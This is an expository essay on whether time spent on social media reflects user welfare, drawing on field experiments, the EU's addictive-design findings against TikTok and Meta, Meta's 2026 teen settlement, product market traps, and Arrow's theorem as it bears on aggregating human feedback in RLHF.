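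Engagement can mislead even without an impulsive self. Suppose someone wants to learn how to fix a tap, and the platform replaces short, clear videos with a drawn-out series. If q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 but v falls from 3 to 1.5, the session doubles to 10 items and utility halves to 5. In this model, the feed with the longest sessions can fail to be the best one for the user only if it has more pull, or a longer span of interest with less value per item. If nothing on a platform has much pull and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such platforms to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

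A defender of revealed preference can object that the model leaves out what the impulsive self enjoys. If each of the five extra items in the stronger-pull case gave one unit of pleasure, and that pleasure counted towards the user's welfare, it would offset the lost time and bring utility back to 10. Whether it should count is a question about welfare that cannot be settled with viewing data.

The model also assumes that people know how a typical visit will turn out, which is why the user quits when utility falls below zero. Someone who underestimates the app's pull might keep opening it despite being worse off for it, so continued use wouldn't even prove that the app does no harm.

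### Paying people to use their phones less

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for self-control problems in a 2022 study. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over about three weeks. They also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their future use, but didn't pay them to set any.

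Over twelve weeks, people with the tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People with perfect self-control would have little reason to restrict themselves in this way. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. In the three weeks after the payments ended, recipients still spent about 19 minutes a day less than others, which suggests that part of the earlier use was habit.

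Allcott and his co-authors fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems, which contradicts the assumption that users can predict their visits accurately.

If 31% of viewing is unwanted, a user who wants five items watches about 7.2. With v = 3 and W = 1, that user's utility would be about 7.8, which is lower than 10 but well above zero. This translation is rough because the two models define unwanted use differently, but it suggests that a person can waste a lot of time on an app and still be better off having it.

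The 31% is also an average, so it could reflect many people who have no trouble stopping and a few who can't. The participants volunteered for a study of phone use in 2020, and TikTok was not among the apps whose use the researchers tried to reduce. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate how much of the time people spend on today's video feeds is unwanted.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

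Researchers can also ask people about individual posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, how it made them feel, and whether it was political.

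Overall, participants rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher than recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from Twitter's ranking would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, participants rated Twitter's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, which would reduce that figure to about 45%.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. The ranking that increased time spent therefore showed users tweets they said they wanted only very slightly more overall, and political tweets they wanted less. It also favoured tweets whose authors sounded angry, by 0.47 standard deviations, and tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. After reading the tweets it selected, participants felt angrier and thought worse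 of their political opponents, though they also felt slightly happier.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Even on reflection, people may want to hear their opponents criticised. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

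The study has some weaknesses. Participants had to judge every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past, and some may have tired of answering. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Re-ranking twenty tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions. Civil posts from political opponents might have done well if there had been more of them.

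### Field tests of other rankings

The audit asked people about tweets in a single sitting. Researchers have to change people's real feeds to find out what a different ranking does over days or weeks.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported one such experiment in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used X (formerly Twitter) through a browser extension. For ten days, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, which makes the experiment a useful model for others. However, they mainly measured hostility between parties, which a feed can reduce without improving its readers' own lives.

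Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the platform more, and some of their political opinions moved to the right. Those who switched away from it showed no matching change in the other direction. The researchers attribute this partly to users who followed conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed and kept following them after leaving it.

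That result complicates the Twitter audit's comparison. The algorithm helped to determine which accounts users followed, so their follow lists don't reflect deliberate choices alone. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that if years of engagement-based ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what authors wrote, the chronological feed would contain some of the same effects. Their comparison could then understate the ranking's effects.

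### When more use does mean more value

Some evidence also supports learning from behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* describes a large field experiment in which personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more consumer surplus than a list of bestsellers did, though some gained more than others. Purchases are better evidence of value than minutes on a free feed, but the result shows that a system can learn something useful from what people do.

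According to Milli and colleagues, studies found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This research has weakened the common story that YouTube's algorithm leads ordinary viewers to those channels step by step. People who arrived through subscriptions and links may have been deliberately looking for what they watched, even if it isn't good for them or for anyone else.

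Companies can also choose better behavioural measures. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self prolongs a visit, but the reflective self decides whether to start one. Return visits are therefore better evidence of people's considered preferences than the length of each visit. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that sending fewer notifications reduced use of the app at first, but that after about a year people used it more and were more satisfied with it. A company that ended the test after two weeks would have seen only the drop in use and kept the notifications.

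Return visits are also an imperfect measure of what is good for users. Habit brings people back too, as the persistent effect of Allcott's payments suggests. In the two-selves model, a visit shows only that the user expects a utility of at least zero, so it doesn't distinguish someone who expects 0.1 from someone who expects 10.

### Asking users

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. If people wanted to watch five items and watched ten, then p/(1−p) is 5 and the pull, p, is 5/6. They warn against minimising users' regret about the extra time, though, since someone who never opens the app has none.

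Platforms can also use surveys to detect pull by comparing users' satisfaction with the length of individual visits. For the feed with the strongest pull in the table, the model predicts an average utility of 2 for visits of one item, about 3.5 for eight items, roughly zero for twenty, and −7 for thirty. On the feed with no pull, utility keeps rising by 2 with each item. If satisfaction rises and then falls as visits get longer, a platform has reason to think its content is valuable but hard to stop watching.

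Far fewer people answer surveys than click, however, and those who answer may differ from the rest. Suppose half of 1,000 viewers liked a video, and 4% of those who liked it and 2% of the others answer a survey. The company receives 20 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, so it concludes that two-thirds of viewers liked the video. Having more viewers doesn't remove this error.

People may also describe the person they would like to be. If someone says she wants more documentaries, her answer may reflect her interests better than her viewing history does, or she may be embarrassed to admit that she prefers quizzes. A survey taken straight after a video can miss the sleep she loses by watching it. If she has grown used to a dull feed, she may call it satisfactory.

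Researchers can combine users' scarce answers with plentiful data on their behaviour. In their earlier paper on measuring value, Milli, Belli and Hardt treated a click on Twitter's "See less often" button as strong evidence that a user did not value a tweet. They then used the relationship between that button and likes, replies and other actions to estimate how strongly each action indicates value. This avoids assuming that every reply is approval, but it depends on assumptions about why people press the button. A user might press it because a good article has appeared for the third time that day.

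### YouTube from clicks to surveys

YouTube has changed its measures for several of these reasons. It originally recommended videos that people were likely to click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began favouring watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a senior YouTube engineer, later recalled that views immediately fell by about 20%. The company accepted the loss because it thought people who kept watching a video were getting more from it than people who clicked and left.

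YouTube also aimed to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and did so that October. Watch time fixes one fault of clicks, since a viewer who feels cheated by a thumbnail usually leaves. In the two-selves model, though, watch time is session length, so a billion hours could come from long interest, strong pull or both.

YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. In a 2021 account of the system, Goodrow wrote that the company counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Since most people never fill in a survey, a model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have rated the video. YouTube checks these predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

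This partly answers Sgarro and Ramachandran's objection that YouTube treats time spent as time wanted, since the company evidently doesn't think the two are always the same. But valued watchtime still measures time. If a viewer gives five stars to both a five-minute repair guide and a fifty-minute drama, the drama counts ten times as much, even if the guide saved her the cost of a plumber. Once the system optimises predicted ratings, it will also favour videos whose ratings the model overestimates, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Held-back answers can reveal that error only if YouTube keeps collecting them from people who have watched what the system now recommends.

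Outsiders can't tell how much difference the surveys make, because that depends on the weight YouTube gives them when they conflict with total viewing. They would learn more from a test in which the company accepted less viewing in exchange for higher survey ratings than from knowing that the surveys exist.

### Regulators and a jury

European regulators have begun to challenge engagement-based design under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission thinks that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode", which is close to Kleinberg's impulsive self. A TikTok spokesperson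 called the Commission's description of TikTok "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Meta (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The article calls the legal basis contestable and says the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

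The two-selves model gives some support to the demand for breaks. Suppose a platform replaces one item in ten with a break that has no value and no pull, and leaves the user's interest intact. On the feed with the strongest pull in the table, sessions shorten from 15 items to about 10, and utility rises from 0 to about 5. On the feed with no pull, the same breaks reduce utility from 10 to about 9.4. Breaks help users who can't stop and slightly reduce utility for those who can, so their overall effect depends on how many users are in each group.

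A recommender could also stop automatically. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes that a system should suggest an outing only if the benefit will probably exceed the cost of the trip. Another version of the rule compares the suggestion with the best thing the person would have found without help. To apply either rule to a video feed, a company would need to estimate W, what the viewer would otherwise be doing. It can't observe this directly because its records end when the viewer leaves.

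The Commission's findings of 6 November go further than the earlier ones because they concern the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows them. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that they knew of no earlier enforcement action like it anywhere. They had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, focusing on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless on its own, but they think hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer's mental health.

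The two-selves model can't represent this kind of harm, because it gives every item the same average value regardless of what came before. A fuller model would let that average value, v, fall with repetition and possibly become negative. Time spent would then be an even worse guide, since the viewers harmed most could also watch most.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on how long they watch. It says tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Making those controls work would benefit users under almost any theory of welfare. Relying on explicit requests alone is riskier, because a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting. Protecting her requires some judgement about what is good for her, as well as better evidence of what she wants.

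TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine and contest the Commission's evidence before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual global revenue. Outsiders can't fully check the findings yet because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them.

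The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is meant to protect children online. Martin reports that it would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Under that wording, a company could comply by adding a survey with a very small weight, which would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood and that this had harmed her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok had settled before the trial. Meta and Google said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming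 platform, not a social media site.

Jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence had contributed substantially to one person's injuries. They could answer yes even if most users benefit from every extra hour, just as a drug that helps most patients can injure someone its maker failed to warn. A win for the companies on appeal wouldn't establish that time spent is a good measure of welfare either, since appeals are often decided on legal questions such as which claims the law allows.

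### Evidence that would settle the matter

TikTok reports a lot of data in its risk assessment, but the data don't show whether its safeguards work. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to permitted videos may harm well-being. Its main remedy is a "dispersion" system that breaks up runs of similar videos. To support its claim that the remaining risk is only medium, the company cites how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove. Isola also objects that TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, rather than by whether they change what people see.

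A useful test would start by asking people how long they want to spend on a feed and what they hope to get from it. Researchers would then have each person spend a month with the usual feed and a month with one trained on survey answers or explicit requests, in random order. Afterwards, each person would choose which feed to keep for another month. Unlike users in an ordinary A/B test, they would have tried both feeds and would have to use the one they chose.

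If most people chose the feed on which they spent more time, and slept and felt at least as well while using it, critics of engagement would have to concede much of their argument. If most chose the feed on which they spent less time, the company could no longer cite extra minutes as evidence that it was giving them what they want. The researchers would need to follow people long enough to see habits form or fade. They would also need to report results separately for teenagers and for the heaviest users, because an average could hide severe harm to a small group.

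Some people might choose the feed that draws them in more and feel worse for it. People who equate welfare with preference would interpret that result differently from people who don't. The experiment couldn't settle which of them is right, but it would show how often their disagreement matters.

TikTok already has data from a comparison of this kind. Martin describes an internal review that found the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after the feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death can't establish what the withheld changes would have done, but comparing millions of users with and without them could show whether they reduced repeated exposure and how much they reduced viewing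 time. The case also raises an ethical problem for future tests, because a company that withholds a protection it expects to work is experimenting on people who haven't agreed to take the risk.

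## What individual valuations miss when people affect one another

A better measure could correct for mistakes, such as scrolling longer than one means to, but adding up what people want can go wrong even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three friends all use a new app, and each is worse off by 2 than before it appeared. If one of them stopped while the other two kept using it, that friend would be worse off by 10 instead. Each friend would therefore be right to pay up to 8 to keep using the app while the others do. Their valuations add up to 24, yet the app leaves them worse off by 6 in total.

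The 24 is misleading because each friend is comparing having the app with being the only one without it. That comparison is right for deciding whether to use the app, but to judge whether the app is good for them, the friends need to compare everyone having it with nobody having it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product that they would rather nobody used.

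### The cost of being the one who leaves

"Utility" here means how well off someone is, in dollars, compared with a world without the product. Write u(1, X) for the utility of a user when a share X of other people also use the product, and u(0, X) for the utility of a non-user. For a free product, a person's individual surplus is u(1, X) − u(0, X), the difference between using it and going without while everyone else carries on. This is consumer surplus as economists usually measure it. The surplus from the product's existence is just u(1, X), because a world without the product counts as zero. So:

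individual surplus = surplus from the product's existence − utility of being a non-user

Economists usually assume that a product has no effect on people who don't use it, which is reasonable for toasters. Under that assumption, the two surpluses are equal, and adding up individual valuations gives the right answer. If the product makes non-users worse off, the last term is negative, and individual surplus overstates how much the product benefits people.

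The average TikTok user in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues wanted $55 to leave for four weeks while others stayed, but would have given up $24 to have everyone leave. Putting these into the formula gives

55 = −24 − (−79).

Being the only student without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus where no one uses it. This figure is calculated from the other two and was not stated by any student.

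### Paying students to leave alone or together

The experiment ran in the summer of 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. The main samples included 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and, for comparison, 272 users of maps apps. Each user first stated the minimum payment they would accept to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. A computer would then draw an offer for a randomly chosen student. If the offer was above the student's minimum, the student would leave the app and receive the full offer. Overstating the minimum couldn't raise the payment and could lose the deal, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

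The researchers then described a mass deactivation, which would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. One student would decide whether all the participating students left the platform, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to compensate them. Respondents chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying. If a student preferred everyone to leave, the researchers offered them money to keep things as they were. The amount a student turned down shows what a campus without the platform was worth to them.

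| Average for users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Maps apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual surplus | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Surplus from the product's existence | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Implied utility of being a non-user | −$79 | −$53 | −$32 |

About 90% of users wanted to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram if others stayed. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave, even without payment. Students who didn't use the platforms were even more in favor of this, and 83% of those without TikTok would have paid to get others off it.

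These results come from the November 2024 version of the paper. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) published the final article in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, and again found that welfare is positive on the standard measure and negative once non-users' losses are included. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), cites the published article and repeats the TikTok and Instagram averages and the 60% and 46% figures. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute still uses slightly larger numbers from an earlier draft, including $59 and $28 for TikTok.

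### Why quitting together may not last

The researchers also asked users how much they would need to be paid to leave if the other participating students had already been asked to leave for money. The average fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. With the TikTok figure, we can fill in all four possibilities for a student with the average TikTok valuations.

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
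|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −24 | 39 |
| She doesn't | −79 | 0 |

The average student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by 55 if they stay and by 39 if they leave. But if every student stays for this reason, they all end up at −24, when they could have had 0 by all leaving. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to escape than a coordination failure, such as a town stuck with an inferior phone network, because the average student would want to go back once everyone had left. Some agreements to leave might still hold, since 28% of TikTok users wanted no payment to leave once the others had been asked to.

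The table also shows why network effects are easy to misread. A product has network effects when the gain from using it, compared with not using it, grows as more people join. This growth usually suggests that the product is getting better, as a telephone does when there are more people to call. TikTok's gain grows from 39 to 55 because both options got worse for these students as others joined, and not using TikTok got worse faster. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few with access, or may like the videos but dislike the socialising that comes with them.

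A company can profit from this without improving anything. Suppose it makes life without TikTok worse by another $10 and leaves users' experience unchanged. Individual surplus rises from $55 to $65, and fewer people leave. As possible examples of such features, the 2026 brief notes that TikTok hides video comments from people without accounts and X blocks them from seeing full threads. A company that tests a feature like this by counting sign-ups and time spent will record a success, because those measures leave out the people the feature harms.

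### How far to trust the numbers

Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who love a platform may be more likely to refuse. The researchers could check this for Instagram, where 57% of those willing to take part said they would rather live in a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share. The sample was also mostly female and made up entirely of students, so we can infer little from it about other groups, such as retired people who use Facebook to see their grandchildren.

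Only 33% of TikTok users wanted a world without TikTok, although 60% had wanted everyone to leave for four weeks when asked the question about money. Perhaps many would enjoy a month off TikTok along with their friends but don't want to lose the app for good.

Respondents may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. It never did, because the researchers didn't recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, and they admit that their instructions came close to deception. Instagram users put the chance at 45% on average. Valuations were no less negative among those who thought it more likely, so doubt probably doesn't explain the result.

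The maps apps raise a more serious problem. The researchers included them to test whether students simply dislike big technology companies or seeing other people stare at phones. Students' surplus from the existence of maps apps was positive, but $32 lower than their individual surplus, and it is hard to believe that people feel left out when they don't use Google Maps. If that $32 reflects distaste or a quirk of the questions, some of the gap for social media may too. Subtracting $32 from each platform's gap would make the surplus from existence positive, at $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram.

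That correction is probably too harsh. A student who hates eating with friends who are on their phones is suffering real harm, and people are more likely to scroll through Instagram at dinner than to study a map. Instagram's gap is also $21 larger than the gap for the maps apps, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the evidence that being left out harms students is stronger than the evidence that the average student would be better off without the platforms.

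Students' reasons for staying fit the idea of a trap better for Instagram than for TikTok. Among users who wanted a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram said they stayed for fear of missing out, compared with 40% on TikTok. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, so weak self-control probably explains some of what looks like a trap there.

### A real ban and a larger survey

In January 2025 a federal law was about to ban TikTok in the United States, so its users faced a real prospect of mass deactivation. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked 900 users aged 18 to 27 what they would need in exchange for giving up another app if only they lost TikTok, and if everyone did. Under the ban, the share who valued the other app more exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points for Instagram, 16 for YouTube and 15.5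 for Snapchat. When users imagined that only they would lose TikTok, Snapchat became no more valuable on balance. They mainly used Snapchat to talk to friends, who would have had no reason to move there while they still had TikTok.

This study measures what people would switch to, not whether they would be better off without TikTok, so it isn't a replication. But it confirms, with different people and a more believable scenario, that a valuation can change a lot when everyone else is affected too.

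Other researchers conclude that social media generates significant value. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. On average, users wanted between $78 and $101 to give up one of these platforms for a month. Across each platform's users, this comes to between $53 billion and $215 billion a year.

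The figures from Aral and colleagues don't contradict the students', because they measure individual surplus, with everyone else still on the platform. The average for Instagram was $91. If being left out costs the average American user $53, as it did the students, Instagram's existence is still worth $38 to that user. If it costs more than $91, the user would be better off if Instagram didn't exist. Nobody can tell which is true by asking people what they would accept to leave while everyone else stays, however many people answer. The national totals also depend somewhat on the fewer than 1% of respondents who wanted more than $1,000, some of whom may earn a living on the platforms.

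### Taxes and bad networks

A theoretical paper by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton explains how such a network could start. In their account, as described in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026), a few "instigators" join early because they gain visibility and status. "Resistors", who dislike the platform, then join because staying away becomes worse than joining. Competition for likes and followers speeds this up, so a platform can grow by intensifying a contest that makes its users worse off. Instagram tested hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021. Other research cited in the paper found that hiding them reduced loneliness and negative feelings, but Instagram made the change optional.

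Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms others. Suppose the government charges $45 for four weeks of TikTok. If nobody else on campus uses it, the average student gains only $39 from joining, so she stays away. But if everyone else uses it, she would lose $55 by leaving, so she pays the tax and stays. The tax then increases her loss from $24 to $69, unless the government returns the money. Akerlof and his co-authors conclude that breaking up an established network may take a very high tax or a ban.

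Bursztyn and colleagues are more hopeful about moderate taxes, because the people who value the platform least would leave first, and the rest would then feel less pressure to stay. They oppose broad bans for adults because many users benefit. Even on TikTok, 40% of users in the experiment didn't want everyone to leave.

### The Meta settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a case in which American states accused it of harming children, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) sets out the terms for users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

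- Facebook and Instagram share a limit of two hours a day, which a teenager can turn off only with a parent's permission.
- By default, teenagers can't post or view feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised, and parents can require it.
- Like counts are hidden by default.
- Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block.

A teenager who logs off alone at midnight may miss what her friends post at 1 a.m. If the app shuts for all of them, there is less to miss. A default that covers everyone can therefore help people who wouldn't choose the same limit for themselves, including those with perfect self-control. Keeping messages available also means teenagers miss less while they are off the feed. The non-personalised feed does less to solve this problem, because a teenager who chooses it alone may not see the videos her friends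 are discussing.

Parents can face the same problem as their children. If most parents lift the two-hour limit, a parent who keeps it makes her child one of the few who have to stop. Keeping the limit therefore gets harder as more parents drop it.

Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) explains that Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years. Meta will pay about $5.3 billion more only if YouTube and TikTok each pay about the same amount and adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the settlement also names Snap, and that Meta would extend its night block and tighten its daily limit if its rivals accepted equivalent duties. They give a total of $17.1 billion, which is lower than the total of about $18 billion in AEI's *Meta's Multistate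 Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The difference may come from a separate agreement with Texas, which AEI includes.

Meta's argument that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" is self-serving, but there is some evidence for it. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues studied University of Chicago students who took part together in a two-week challenge to limit their use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day. The 106 participants with usable data cut their time on the two apps by about 32 minutes a day and spent 27 minutes more on other social apps, or 86% of the time they saved. Their total screen time rose by 13 minutes. The challenge had no control group, and Bursztyn and Gentzkow hold equity in Nomo, the company that ran it. In earlier studies, people who gave up a platform alone moved only 9% to 41% of the time they saved to other social apps.

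If teenagers respond similarly, a company that limits its own app loses viewing time to its rivals and does little for teenagers' sleep. Each company might accept a limit that covered all of them but refuse to go first. Meta can't get TikTok to close at midnight, just as a teenager can't get her friends to log off, but a rule that covers every large platform could do both.

The condition about money is harder to defend on these grounds. If TikTok adopted the same limits and paid nothing, teenagers would have the same protection. Requiring rivals to pay $5.3 billion each mainly ensures that Meta's competitors also face a large bill. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The arrangement gives the officials who decide what TikTok must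 do a financial reason to prefer Meta's terms. A legislature could bind every company without that conflict of interest.

TikTok settled with Alabama a month later and made similar product changes. According to Keller, it will pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. This gives Alabama a reason to want other states to accept TikTok's offer, whether or not the terms are good for children in those states.

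### Testing limits on whole schools

Limiting individual teenagers' use would repeat the error in the individual valuations, because each teenager would have to log off while her friends stayed on. Randomly assigning whole schools would be a fairer test. Some schools would have no limits, some would have limits only on Meta's apps, and others would have the same limits on every large platform. Comparing the last two groups would show how much it matters whether Meta's rivals adopt the limits too. In the schools without limits, a few volunteers could have limits while their friends did not, which would show how much the effect depends on friends having them too.

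The researchers would need to record time on all apps and devices, including accounts registered to adults, since teenagers who use Instagram less may just have moved elsewhere. Sleep, time with friends and feelings of being left out matter more than time spent on apps. The study would also need to include teenagers who never used the platforms, because part of the expected benefit goes to them, and those whose closest friends live far away, because they might lose the most.

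At the end, each student could say what it would be worth to her to lift the limit for herself alone, and for the whole school. If she would pay to lift her own limit but also pay to keep the school's limits in place, the limits would have freed her from a trap. The case for the limits would be much weaker if most students would pay to lift them for everyone, or if students slept no better with them.

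The settlement's independent auditor can't answer these questions, because it will have access to Meta's raw data but not to records of what teenagers do on other companies' apps. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to learn even what happened on Instagram.

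## Can disagreeing people's preferences be combined into one ranking?

Ann, Bob and Cara want to watch a film together, and each of them ranks the same three candidates.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Suppose three friends are choosing among films A, B and C. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Cara prefer C to A. Whichever film they pick, two of the three would rather watch the same other film. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Better data about the friends' preferences wouldn't help, because each friend's own ranking is already consistent.

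If voters in a large electorate each ranked three options at random, majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time, and more often with more options. Real preferences aren't random, and cycles seem to be rare in elections. But they may be more common when people rank an AI assistant's answers, because a question can have many more possible answers than an election has candidates.

### Arrow's theorem

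In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have the same problem. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out the first four.

- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Consistency.** The group ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
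- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- **No dictator.** No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The proof assumes the first four and shows that somebody must be a dictator. A group is decisive if society follows its members on every pair of options they agree about. The whole population is decisive by unanimity.

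1. A group that prevails on one pair against everyone else is decisive on all pairs. Suppose it prevails on A over C. Let its members rank A, C, D in that order, and let everyone else put C above both A and D. Society puts A above C because the group does, and C above D because everybody does, so it must put A above D. The others could have ranked A and D either way, so by independence the group always prevails on that pair too. Similar steps cover the rest.
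2. Any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Split it in two, and give one part Ann's ranking, the other part Bob's, and everyone outside it Cara's. Both parts put B above C, so society does as well. If society also puts A above C, it is siding with Ann's part against everyone else. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, which only Bob's part wants. Either way, one part has prevailed alone and is therefore decisive.

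Repeating the second step eventually leaves one decisive person.

Sen's solution was to give the rule information beyond rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose we could measure on a common scale how much each friend would enjoy each film.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Adding up how much people enjoy each option gives a ranking without cycles, and the comparison between A and B doesn't depend on C. This method therefore satisfies Arrow's other conditions, if independence allows for how much people like A and B and not just the order they put them in. But Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person's enjoyment is measured on a private scale, with no way to compare one person's gain with another's. Robbins thought no observation could make that comparison.

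### How an assistant learns from many judges

Companies face the same problem when they train AI assistants on human judgements. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its main steps.

1. Judges see two answers to the same request and say which they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, r, to everybody's judgements at once.
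3. They train the assistant to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before.

The reward model usually assumes that

probability that a judge prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

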